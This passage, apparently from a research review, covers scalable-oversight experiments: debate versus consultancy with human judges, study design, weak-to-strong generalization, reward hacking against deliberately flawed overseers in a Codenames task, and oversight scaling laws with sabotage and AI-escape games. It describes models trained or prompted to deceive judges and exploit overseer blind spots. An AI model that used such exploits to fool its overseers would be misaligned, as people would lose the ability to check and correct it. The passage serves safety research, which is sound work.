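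The time limit in the first study controlled the gap poorly. Most workers answered before the 90 seconds were up, and in pilots, changing the limit to 60 or 120 seconds made almost no difference to accuracy. Judges who can click on an extract and read the text around it also have little reason to rely on a stranger's argument. Michael and colleagues suspected that debate did better in their study because their judges had no story to skim and could question the debaters. Their debates also had no fixed end, so a debater who lied always risked being challenged.

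### Judges who never saw the text

For that study, Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, mostly members of a university debating team, who served as both debaters and judges. With human debaters, judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers. Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. But the 10-point difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant, and the comparison wasn't fully controlled. The team added consultancy four months after it began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over time.

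Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 played the debaters and consultants. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. When it defended a wrong answer as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% when human consultants did so. Judges were right 74% of the time when GPT-4 defended the right answer as a consultant. Repeated quotations also made up 35% of the quoted material in GPT-4's debates.

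Within months, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got different results with a newer model and a better way of using it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, they had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used a second model to select the most persuasive. Their software marked a quotation as verified only if it exactly matched the story, and they told judges to trust only verified quotations. They began with 30 recruits and kept 21, selecting them by their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. This avoided using the correct answers, which a real overseer wouldn't have.

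In the final test, the judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Judges who saw only the question and the answers were right 60% of the time. So the tie that Michael and colleagues found between AI debate and AI consultancy no longer holds. It reflected how badly GPT-4 argued with the prompts they gave it.

Surprisingly, judges were just as accurate when they read a finished debate as when they could question the debaters. In the debate about Pashkov, the judge's questions seemed to draw out the decisive evidence, but a good opponent may usually bring up such evidence without being asked. The most common cause of mistakes in debate was a weak case by the model defending the right answer, often because it chose poor quotations.

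Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depended on verified quotations, without which a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Neither they nor Michael and colleagues compared debate with showing human judges the quotations alone. That comparison matters because Parrish and colleagues found that extracts helped while arguments didn't, and the Google DeepMind team found that search results and quotations helped people more than an AI's reasoning did. Some of debate's benefit may therefore have come from two opposing readers searching the text for evidence.

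### Non-programmers judging code

A New York University team that included several of the same researchers then tried to create a real skill gap. They showed judges with no programming experience a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and asked which output the function would produce. Either two models debated the outputs or a single consultant defended one chosen at random. Nothing was hidden from the judges, and they could use a search engine.

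The team ran two pilots, each with five judges who had previously worked on the experiments by Khan and colleagues. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies on the same four questions. The first used GPT-4 Turbo and fairly easy questions. The second used Claude 3 Opus and much harder ones, of the kind a programmer might face in a job interview. The honest and dishonest models received the same prompts. The team had tried giving them different prompts before the pilots, but the two sides had always differed noticeably in style or formatting.

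The judges did well in consultancy, which was a problem for the experiment. If a dishonest consultant can't fool people who know nothing about programming, there is no gap for a model to exploit and no failure for debate to correct. The models couldn't argue competently for wrong outputs on easy questions, and on harder questions even the models defending the right output made too many mistakes. The team never found questions that the models could both answer reliably and lie about convincingly.

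The team tried several times to improve the lies. Claude 3 Opus refused to cooperate when the prompt hinted at deception, so they removed every explicit instruction to mislead. They also gave the models a record of each step of the program's execution. For the dishonest side, another copy of Claude had altered this record to support the wrong output, but this changed little. The team dropped the project in its original form but didn't regard it as evidence against debate, and twenty sessions per pilot would have been too few to settle the matter.

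The judges also made little use of the search engine, visiting fewer than one website on average in both pilots. They could have asked both models what to search for, which would have given them some evidence from outside the debate. Future experiments may need to train judges to use their tools, since providing the tools isn't enough to simulate a well-equipped overseer.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes on short programs, so the second obstacle has probably shrunk. Getting a model to defend something false still takes some care. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and required each debater to stick to one consistent line of argument. They feared that the two debaters, which were trained to be truthful, might otherwise exploit ambiguous wording and end up defending the same position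 in different words.

### Disputed claims and unfamiliar science

Researchers have recently asked people to judge claims about the real world. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues selected 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, first alone and then after three rounds with GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles.

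Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Their confidence was also better calibrated after debate, though they were overconfident with both protocols. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both among sceptics and among people who accepted the consensus. Consultancy raised the sceptics' accuracy by five points, and the difference between the two protocols wasn't significant for them. Among people who accepted the consensus, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points, but about half of that was because consultancy lowered their accuracy by 7.5 points.

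Unlike the models in the code pilots, these consultants could mislead the judges. Going by the figures that Rahman and colleagues report, judges were right in about 84% of the sessions with a truthful consultant and only 37% of those with an untruthful one. At the start of the untruthful sessions, 61% of the judges were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar result from a series of experiments on one-to-one persuasion. When people had little confidence in their initial view, language models were equally persuasive whether they argued for a truth or a falsehood. People who were already confident in the truth resisted falsehoods better, but confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

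Carro and colleagues tested people on ten scientific and technological topics that few of them would know much about. One question was whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Each person chose an answer, read a debate and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The study included 507 human judgments across five experiments. Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could improve with practice.

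Accuracy rose significantly with debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Debate started low partly because the design aimed for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic. The final 57.6% is less impressive than the gain, since guessing would have scored 50%. It matches 53 right answers from 92 people, and if that was the sample size, it can't be clearly distinguished from guessing. A significant gain with debate and none with consultancy also doesn't establish that the two protocols differ.

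Combining several judges may help more. When Carro and colleagues weighted the votes in a group of judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Even 65.3% would be a poor basis for deciding whether to trust a system on something important.

### How well withheld texts predicted the other results

The studies that compared both protocols can be set side by side. "Before" means accuracy without any help from a debater or consultant.

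| Study | Judges lacked | Arguments by | Before | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | The story | GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Knowledge of disputed claims | GPT-4o | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of unfamiliar science | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

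Debate beat consultancy by nine or ten points in every comparison except the early test with GPT-4. The experiments with withheld stories therefore predicted debate's advantage surprisingly well, but they greatly overestimated judges' accuracy. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% when judges lacked only a story, but to only 70% or 58% when they lacked knowledge.

The missing quotations are a plausible reason for the drop, but the studies also differed in other ways. Khan and colleagues selected their judges and gave them weeks of practice, while Carro and colleagues' judges each saw a single short debate. Beating consultancy also isn't enough to make debate useful, since half the consultants were defending a wrong answer. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, where the model was usually right and the questions needed specialist knowledge, reading arguments for both answers gave people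 no significant overall advantage.

Knowledge is also easier to supply than skill. Someone who has never heard of a supersonic crash can understand the difference between a commercial flight and a test flight as soon as a debater mentions it. Only in the pilot studies on code did judges have all the information they needed but fail to understand it, and those studies ended before the team could compare the protocols properly. It is therefore still unclear whether debate would keep its advantage if judges lacked skill rather than knowledge.

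## Running oversight studies with human participants

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that protocols such as debate depend on human psychology as well as machine learning, and that only experiments can show whether people judge well enough. They suspected that debate works only if the judge's skill is above some threshold. A judge who can follow an argument, and will drop a bias once a debater exposes it, could reach answers beyond their own ability, but if the judge accepts whatever confirms a prejudice, debaters will win by exploiting it.

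Models in 2019 couldn't hold a real debate, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters. They had tried this informally at OpenAI. In one debate on theoretical computer science, even the layperson who was present believed the liar, because the layperson had misunderstood the question and the honest debater hadn't noticed. For the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout. Most AI safety researchers have no training in designing experiments like these, so Irving and Askell called for social scientists to join them. They also asked whether some people are much better judges than others, whether training helps, and whether good judgment in one subject carries over to another.

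When they announced the paper, Irving and Askell said that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. Michael and colleagues later ran the all-human debates. Jain and colleagues now describe oversight as fundamentally a problem of human-computer interaction, and want closer collaboration with that field. Human uplift studies, which measure how access to AI changes people's performance, face many of the same difficulties. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such studies. Eight of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews had social scientists on the team.

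### Finding people who don't know the answers

Many researchers recruit through Prolific, an online platform where they can accept only people who had nearly all their work approved in earlier studies. A good approval record suggests that someone is careful, but it doesn't show whether they know anything about contract law. Asking about people's background helps a little. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues recorded participants' medical, legal and constructed-language experience, none of which significantly predicted their answers.

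A more direct check is to have people answer each question before they get any help. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants did little better than guessing at this stage, so they were clearly non-experts. Carro and colleagues point out that without these answers, researchers also can't tell whether a correct verdict came from the debate or from something the judge already knew.

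Some recruits will still turn out to know too much. Bowman's group removed its two highest scorers, but excluding people after the main test lets researchers choose participants based on the results they want to explain. It is safer to screen people on separate questions, fix the cutoff in advance and report the results with and without the exclusions. Choosing obscure topics, as Recchia and colleagues did, makes such recruits rarer.

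Researchers also need to remove people who aren't trying. Recchia and colleagues replaced anyone in their first study who averaged less than two minutes per question or failed more than three comprehension questions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) excluded 31 of 400 submissions because the participant failed a check on the story or read faster than 400 words per minute.

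Attention checks can exclude the wrong people. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, the researchers realised that their checks demanded more reading comprehension than usual. They paid everyone who failed but still used the failures to filter the data. In an oversight study, a check this hard would remove weak judges along with careless ones, leaving judges closer to the model's level than the researchers intended.

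Selecting for good judges is reasonable if real overseers would be selected the same way. Irving and Askell point out that the aim is to build something that works, not to describe average people. But selecting judges by their agreement with one another, as Khan and colleagues did, could introduce bias by favouring people who share the same mistake.

### Training, pay and what participants know

People need practice with an unfamiliar protocol, but feedback can also teach them how far to trust the model. This may have happened in Bowman's study, where participants saw the answers. In the cognitive bias study, participants had one practice round with immediate feedback and then judged a single debate. People can learn how the task works from one round without learning much about how often the model is wrong.

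Researchers must also decide what to tell participants about the model's reliability. Recchia and colleagues said that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Giving an exact figure could have revealed answers in their first study, where the model was right on exactly three of each participant's four questions. Anyone who caught the one mistake could then have accepted the other three answers without checking them. But the vague wording fits a model that is right 60% of the time as well as one that is right 95% of the time, and someone who assumes 95% has good reason to defer. Asking participants to estimate the model's accuracy would help researchers distinguish blind trust from a reasonable response to a wrong estimate.

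Paying for correct answers encourages effort, but it also rewards people for deferring to a model that is usually right. In the second wave of their second study, Recchia and colleagues offered freelancers $15 per correct answer. Someone who copied GPT-4 every time would have earned about three-quarters of the available bonuses. In the first study, telling people about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect. But they could earn it only if an AI imitating their questioning became at least ten points more accurate, and nobody did.

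Changing the rules partway through a study makes its results harder to interpret. Between the two waves, Recchia and colleagues added the $15 bonus, required written reasoning and relaxed the instructions on how to use spare research time. GPT-4's research questions seemed to do harm only in the first wave, but the waves also involved different people, so there is no way to tell which of the rule changes, if any, made the difference.

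### Keeping other AI tools out

If a participant secretly consults another chatbot, the study no longer tests the overseer the researchers intended. If that chatbot is newer than the model used in the study, the result partly measures the newer model. When people in an unassisted group consult a chatbot, the protocol under test also looks less useful than it is.

Recchia and colleagues banned generative AI in their second study and had participants record their screens while they researched each question. However, a screen recording can't show whether a participant used AI on another device, such as a phone. At least one participant also delegated the task to someone else, which the rules allowed.

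*People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026), an auction experiment, used a CAPTCHA and "honeypot" questions, which are traps for automated respondents. It excluded one participant and kept 1,395. Such traps are better at catching software that fills in a whole survey than a person who asks a chatbot about one hard question. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, suggests giving participants devices with monitoring tools installed.

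Participants can also pass information to one another. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the researchers isolated participants as far as possible to prevent copying. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of people reviewing court cases, the assisted and unassisted groups worked in separate rooms. Running a study in person makes supervision easier but recruitment harder. Each group in the court case study produced 204 evaluations at 12 per person, so it had 17 people.

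### The same people or different people

In a within-subject design, the same people work under every condition, as Bowman's participants did when they answered questions with and without the model. Differences in ability between participants then largely cancel out, but what people learn in one condition can affect how they perform in the next. Randomising the order of the conditions helps balance these effects.

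A between-subject design assigns each participant to only one condition. Jain and colleagues split their participants into ten groups, averaging 72 people each, to compare nine kinds of AI assistance with none. As a result, nobody who had seen the AI's verdicts later served as an unassisted rater in the same round. This design requires more participants, however, because chance differences between the groups add noise.

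Neither design by itself shows what happens as people get used to a model. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance examined this. They distinguish several effects. Suppose, for example, that people score 60% alone and 70% the first time they use an assistant. After weeks of use, they check it less and score 65% with it. They are also out of practice, and score only 55% when they lose access.

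The immediate effect is the initial gain of ten points. The habituation effect is the loss of five points from getting used to the assistant, and the skilling effect is the loss of five points in unaided work. The global effect compares constant use with never using the assistant. Here it is 65 − 60 = 5 points, the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If researchers switched the assistant on and off at random between questions, they might compare 65% with 55% and report a ten-point gain, twice the global effect.

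To separate these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose that some people always have the assistant, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. Researchers can then compare people who are at the same point in the study but have had different access to the assistant. This design gives less precise estimates for a given number of participants. Their analysis assumes an unchanging algorithm that gives a single recommendation. It therefore doesn't fully cover conversations with a language model, but they expect the same concepts to apply.

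Real overseers would probably work with the same model for months, but a study with one debate per person, like that of Carro and colleagues, can measure only an immediate effect. It would miss a change like the one Jain and colleagues saw by their third wave, when quotations had stopped helping.

### How many judgments are enough

Suppose researchers want to distinguish a protocol that gives 71% accuracy from one that gives 75%. They accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If every judgment is independent, each group needs

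*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.71 and 0.75, this gives about 1,930 judgments per group.

Several answers from one person aren't independent, however. Someone who trusts the model too much is likely to accept more than one of its mistakes. If each person answers *m* questions and the correlation between their answers is *ρ*, the required number of judgments rises by a factor of

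1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With four questions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.3, so each group needs about 2,500 judgments, or about 630 people. Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed, but never below 193 per group. With 48 questions per person, each group would still need about 230 people.

The first study by Recchia and colleagues collected about 384 answers from each of its two groups and measured a four-point difference between them. Even if those answers were independent, the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Its failure to find an overall benefit from showing arguments for both answers is therefore weak evidence that there is no benefit. The finding that participants did worse than the model needed fewer people, because the model's 75% was fixed in advance rather than estimated from a second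 group.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and researchers can estimate the real value from a pilot. It seems to have been lower in the second study by Recchia and colleagues, where individual scores had a standard deviation of four points in one group and six in the other. If each participant gave 48 independent answers and had a 75% chance of getting each one right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about six points. The study could therefore probably have detected a difference of about three points, which makes its null result more informative.

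In the statistical model that Recchia and colleagues fitted, the standard deviation between questions was about three times that between participants. Adding participants therefore can't fully make up for having few questions, such as the 47 that Khan and colleagues used.

The table gives the number of people and judgments after exclusions.

| Study | People | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, both benchmarks | 8 | 1,600 |
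| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | up to 19 | 250 |
| Khan and colleagues, final test | 21 | 953 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | 896 |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 192 | 768 |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 106 | 5,088 |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 | 507 |
| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | 369 | 369 |
| Jain and colleagues, first wave | 475 | about 10,500 |

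Detecting a larger effect takes far fewer judgments. The study by Michael and colleagues reported judge accuracy of 74% for consultancy and 84% for debate. Distinguishing those two figures takes about 260 independent judgments per group, slightly more than the study collected for both protocols combined.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends holding new causal claims to a stricter standard, with a 0.5% risk of a false positive instead of 5%. The four-question example would then need about 1,060 people per group instead of 630. The gain that Carro and colleagues found after debate (p = 0.028) wouldn't meet this standard, and neither would the benefit of showing quotations in the study by Jain and colleagues (p = 0.023).

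The same guidelines call for pre-registration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, exclusion rules and planned analyses before they collect data. This stops them from presenting a pattern they noticed afterwards as one they predicted. Recchia and colleagues pre-registered both studies, then had to correct logical errors in the first plan. Some of that plan's statistical models were also too complicated to fit reliably, so they reported simpler versions alongside them. Because the original plan was public, readers could still see what had changed.

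### Cost, time and ageing models

Judgments that need careful thought are expensive. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants received £18.16 for four answers, or £4.54 per answer. They spent about 29 minutes on the questions and 36 on the tutorial and follow-up tests. At that rate, paying 630 people in each of two groups would cost about £23,000, before platform fees. The second study paid at least $17.50 per answer for about 20 minutes of research, or roughly $89,000 for all 5,088 answers. Simpler judgments take less time. Unassisted raters in the first wave of the study by Jain and colleagues averaged 2.4 minutes per judgment.

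Participants can take longer in a full study than in its pilot. Researchers studying mock jurors planned a $3,000 budget around a pilot with 12 people, who took a median of about 36 minutes. In the full study the median was 48 minutes, and base pay fell from the planned $15 an hour to $12.42.

Models can also change during a study, so people who take part in different weeks may be using different systems. Several of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed worried about this. The usual remedy is to use one fixed version throughout, but that version may be outdated by the time the results are published. Recchia and colleagues, for example, published results in 2025 from 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

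Irving and Askell hoped that comparisons would stay valid longer than absolute scores, so that if one form of debate beat another, it might still do so with better models. But the tie that Michael and colleagues found between debate and consultancy with GPT-4 disappeared with a newer model and better prompting. Researchers who want to know whether a ranking still holds have to rerun at least part of the experiment.

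## Experiments with weak models in place of human overseers

Artificial sandwiching, which uses a weak model as the overseer, avoids most of these costs and cuts the time needed to try a new protocol from weeks to hours. Researchers can also choose from more tasks, because a task only has to be too hard for a model they have deliberately weakened. That model must still be good enough to make a real attempt at the overseer's job. Samuel Bowman, who led the first sandwiching study, named the approach in 2022 and discussed when it would be an adequate substitute for using human overseers.

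In one example, a small chat model judges debates between two larger models about exam questions, and one debater has to argue for a wrong answer. In another, a model that can read only a short text questions a model that can read a long document. The questioner's instructions warn it that the other model isn't always trustworthy.

But a warning doesn't make the long-document model untrustworthy, and if that model is doing its best, the small model should defer to it. If the small model would score 55% alone and the long-document model 85%, a researcher could then report a 30-point gain from oversight even though the small model had checked nothing. Bowman concluded that researchers may have to introduce the misalignment deliberately.

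One reader of his proposal was worried instead that a multiple-choice debate tests only whether supervisors can find out what is true, even though they also have to convey what they want. The reader suggested giving the small model a hidden goal and checking whether the large model ends up serving that goal after the two interact.

### Adding misalignment by hand

The easiest method is to assign the model a wrong answer, as Michael's and Khan's teams did in their experiments with human judges. The researcher then knows exactly when the model is lying and can set how often it lies. But the researcher also chooses which questions it lies about, whereas a model that was really trying to mislead its overseer could lie only on the few questions where a check was unlikely. Judges who know that lies are common will also be more suspicious than someone who has used a reliable assistant for months.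 And the method suits only protocols in which models argue for a side.

Noise is easier to control. Another reader of Bowman's proposal suggested an experiment in which a strong chess program advises a weak one but recommends a random move with some fixed probability. But random mistakes, unlike consistent ones, are easy to remove. If an adviser answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 20% of the time at random, asking each question five times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to about 6%. Bowman doubted whether learning from a noisy adviser was a distinctively alignment-related problem.

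In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as a weak model's, then trained a stronger model on them. The stronger model became substantially more accurate than its labels, but it improved on them very little when the errors came from a weak model that it could easily imitate.

The chess proposal also had a harder version, in which some of the advice comes from a second program trained to lose in ways that only a strong player would notice. The second program targets the overseer's blind spots, as a deceptive system would, but only those the researcher has thought of.

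Researchers can also train a model on a flawed reward and let it find the flaw itself. Earning reward in ways the designer didn't intend is known as reward hacking. This is probably the most realistic of these methods because nobody tells the model to misbehave, but the training doesn't always work. EleutherAI researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit for *Investigating reward hacking*, and had more difficulty than expected getting models to learn the exploits through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize the exploits from one problem to another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized much more readily in fine-tuning experiments. An oversight protocol could therefore look safe only because researchers tested it on a model that was slow to misbehave. When the training does work, researchers still have the advantage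 of knowing which flaw they planted.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, use models as both the supervisor and the system being supervised, with no conversation, debate or other protocol. A small model fine-tuned on correct answers stands in for the human supervisor and labels new examples, making mistakes typical of a small model. A much larger model, which stands in for the superhuman system, then trains on those labels. The experiments test whether the larger model learns the task or learns to reproduce the small model's mistakes.

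"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measures how well a small model can supervise a large one by comparing three scores: the small model's, the large model's after training on the small model's labels, and the large model's after training on correct answers, which is the ceiling. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, weak supervision has recovered half the gap between the small model's score and the ceiling. When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, it typically recovered about half the gap on standard language benchmarks. It recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which of several chatbot replies people would prefer, the prediction that RLHF depends on.

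This experiment tests what the overseen model learns from bad supervision, whereas protocols like debate try to improve the supervision itself. It also avoids the problem of deference, because the small model never sees the large one's answers. However, Burns and colleagues point out two ways the setup differs from people supervising superhuman systems, and both could make the results look better than they should.

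Future models may find it easier to imitate human errors than the large models in these experiments found it to imitate the errors of small models. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a model trained on human judgments might just learn to predict those judgments, mistakes included. The large models in the experiments had no such familiarity with small models, and larger students copied their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did.

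The team tested an extreme version of this by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, so that the student could simply copy it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With an improved training method, which encouraged the student to favor its own confident predictions over the labels, it fell from around 80% to under 5%. So the encouraging results depended heavily on the supervisor being hard for the student to imitate. There is little reason to expect that human overseers would be hard to imitate for a system trained on vast amounts of human writing.

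The other difference is that GPT-4's pretraining data probably contained many questions similar to those in the benchmarks, along with answers by people who knew the subject. Poor labels might be enough to elicit this kind of knowledge. A superhuman system's most important knowledge may never have appeared in any text, which could make it harder to elicit.

Burns and colleagues looked for the same effect in models that had not been trained on such answers. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise two newer models trained on unlabelled images, which recovered 58% and 42% of the gap. The result suggests that leaked answers aren't the whole explanation, although people are still good at recognising what is in a photograph.

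### Overseers with known flaws

Real overseers, whether people or models, have many weaknesses at once, so it is hard to tell which weakness a protocol helped with. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) used overseers written as short computer programs so that the researchers could choose the weakness.

The task was based on the party game Codenames. A player sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses the words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it guesses a bad one. The score is the number of good words it guesses. The player was Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, trained with reinforcement learning to give clues that the overseer rated highly.

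An overseer without flaws finds the bad word closest to the clue and counts the good words that are closer still, which gives the exact score. The researchers also wrote three flawed versions:

- **The lazy overseer** skips two of the six good words, so it sometimes underrates a clue.
- **The negligent overseer** skips two of the four bad words, so it sometimes overrates a clue.
- **The biased overseer** looks at every word but treats two of the bad ones as only half as similar to the clue as they are. This also makes it overrate clues.

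In the basic method, the overseer scores the clue without help. In the team's version of consultancy, the player lists the good words the clue is meant to pick out, and the overseer only decides whether the guesser will choose all of them. Laziness does no harm here, because the overseer no longer has to search the good words. With critiques, a second model points out bad words that the guesser might choose before one of the listed words, and the overseer only decides whether any of these objections is correct. This also deals with negligence. Neither method helps with bias, because a biased overseer makes mistakes in the comparison itself.

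The researchers also paid the model for fooling the overseer. Its reward was

*R* = *R*ₒ + α(*R*ₒ − *R*ᵣ),

where *R*ₒ is the reward from the flawed overseer, *R*ᵣ is what a flawless reference overseer would have given, and α sets the strength of the incentive. When the two overseers agree, the extra term is zero. When the flawed one is more generous, the model gains from the difference. The table gives the true scores after training, first with α = 0 and then with α = 0.75.

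| Overseer | Basic method | Consultancy | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 3.29 / 3.29 | 3.11 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.87 |
| Lazy | 3.06 / 2.71 | 3.11 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.87 |
| Negligent | 2.78 / 1.73 | 2.70 / 2.35 | 2.95 / 2.87 |
| Biased | 2.69 / 1.46 | 2.76 / 2.38 | 2.60 / 2.40 |

Some rows of the table match because the protocol never asks the overseer to do the thing it does badly, so the flaw can't affect training. The researchers confirmed that these runs were identical. In the other rows, the three methods seem about equally good when the overseer is negligent and there is no incentive to cheat (2.78, 2.70 and 2.95). With the incentive, the basic method's score drops to 1.73, while the score for critiques barely changes. An ordinary experiment would have missed most of this difference.

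The negligent overseer would also have missed the problem, since its estimate of the clues' score was 4.00 with the basic method and the incentive. The researchers regard this as the real failure. A model that does badly and gets a low rating is disappointing, but the overseer at least knows not to rely on it.

Consultancy may be less safe than the table suggests. The team also tried a simple search that sampled eight possible clues and kept the one with the highest reward. With consultancy and a negligent overseer, the incentive cut the search's true score from 2.16 to 1.09, a much larger drop than the trained model's. With critiques, the search's score stayed at 3.07. The researchers think the search may have been exploiting noise in the guesser's measure of similarity, and that longer training might have produced stronger effects in the model. In either case, the search was a better optimiser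 than the trained Llama 2 and found ways around consultancy that the model had not.

Critiques scored 0.34 points below the basic method when the overseer had no flaws, even after twice as many training steps. But they required less work from the overseer, which made about 2.3 comparisons per clue instead of nine.

The researchers argue that anyone who expects a sandwiching result to carry over to real use should explain which weakness the protocol makes up for and why it would do so there too. They give the example of someone overseeing a model that drafts legislation. AI assistance could do the careful reading and predict a law's effects, but the person would still have to judge whether those effects serve the law's purpose, and any bias in that judgment would remain. Requiring this explanation is useful, though giving one is harder than the experiments with programs suggest. The negligent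 overseer always recognises a bad word once a critic names it, whereas GPT-4's research questions didn't help the people in Recchia's second study, possibly because they had as much trouble using the questions as finding the mistakes.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

The Codenames experiments kept the overseer's flaws fixed. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) instead varied the abilities of both the overseer and its opponent. They had 14 language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop a possibly stronger opponent. One game was debate, with the judge as overseer, modelled on an earlier study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues. In the other three, the overseer had to identify a hidden traitor, find sabotage in a computer program or keep a simulated AI from escaping.

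Each model received two Elo ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a probability of winning. If the overseer's rating is *E*_G and the opponent's is *E*_H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer whose rating is 400 points lower wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

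The team then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off when further ability made no difference. A simple counting game showed all three stages.

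More able opponents gained more in some games than in others. In debate, judges improved with general ability while the debaters' rating stayed flat, presumably because a better debater arguing for the wrong answer also faced a better one arguing for the right answer. The escape game also favoured more able overseers. Both sides improved at the traitor game, but the overseers improved faster. In the sabotage game, the opponents improved faster, but only because stronger models more often produced sabotage that worked. Their working sabotage was no harder to detect than that of weaker models.

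Engels and colleagues conclude that a good oversight game should favor the overseer when both players are equally able, and that extra ability should help the overseer more than the opponent. Debate seems to fit, but the evidence comes from only 20 questions in each of four question sets, and in one set the judges' ratings hardly rose. In all four games, the researchers prompted the opponents to act adversarially. They would have preferred to fine-tune models to do this, but couldn't with many of the proprietary ones.

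### Chains of overseers

If a gap is too wide for one overseer, a series of smaller steps might cross it. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still, and so on up to the target system. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Since every step has to succeed, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step:

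*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more opportunities to fail. Suppose that general ability is worth the same to both sides, that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability, and that the target is 800 points more able than the first overseer. In a single step, the overseer is effectively 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. With one model halfway between them, both contests are even, so the chain succeeds 25% of the time. With four steps, each overseer is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 33% of the time. A fifth step slightly lowers the chain's success rate. If overseers had no advantage at equal ability, every added intermediary would lower it.

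The team applied this reasoning to the lines they had fitted to their games. For a target 400 Arena points above the first overseer, they estimated that the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the traitor game, 10.0% in the sabotage game and 9.4% in the escape game. The estimates were lower for stronger targets. The debate figure is only slightly above chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

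These numbers are extrapolated from the fitted lines, because no games were played across a gap that wide. The weakest of the 14 models had an Arena score of 1,103 and the strongest, a version of GPT-4o, had 1,377, a difference of only 274 points. The estimates assume that neither side's rating levels off beyond that range and that the steps are independent. If one flawed overseer passes its blind spot on to the next, the later steps may fail for the same reason.

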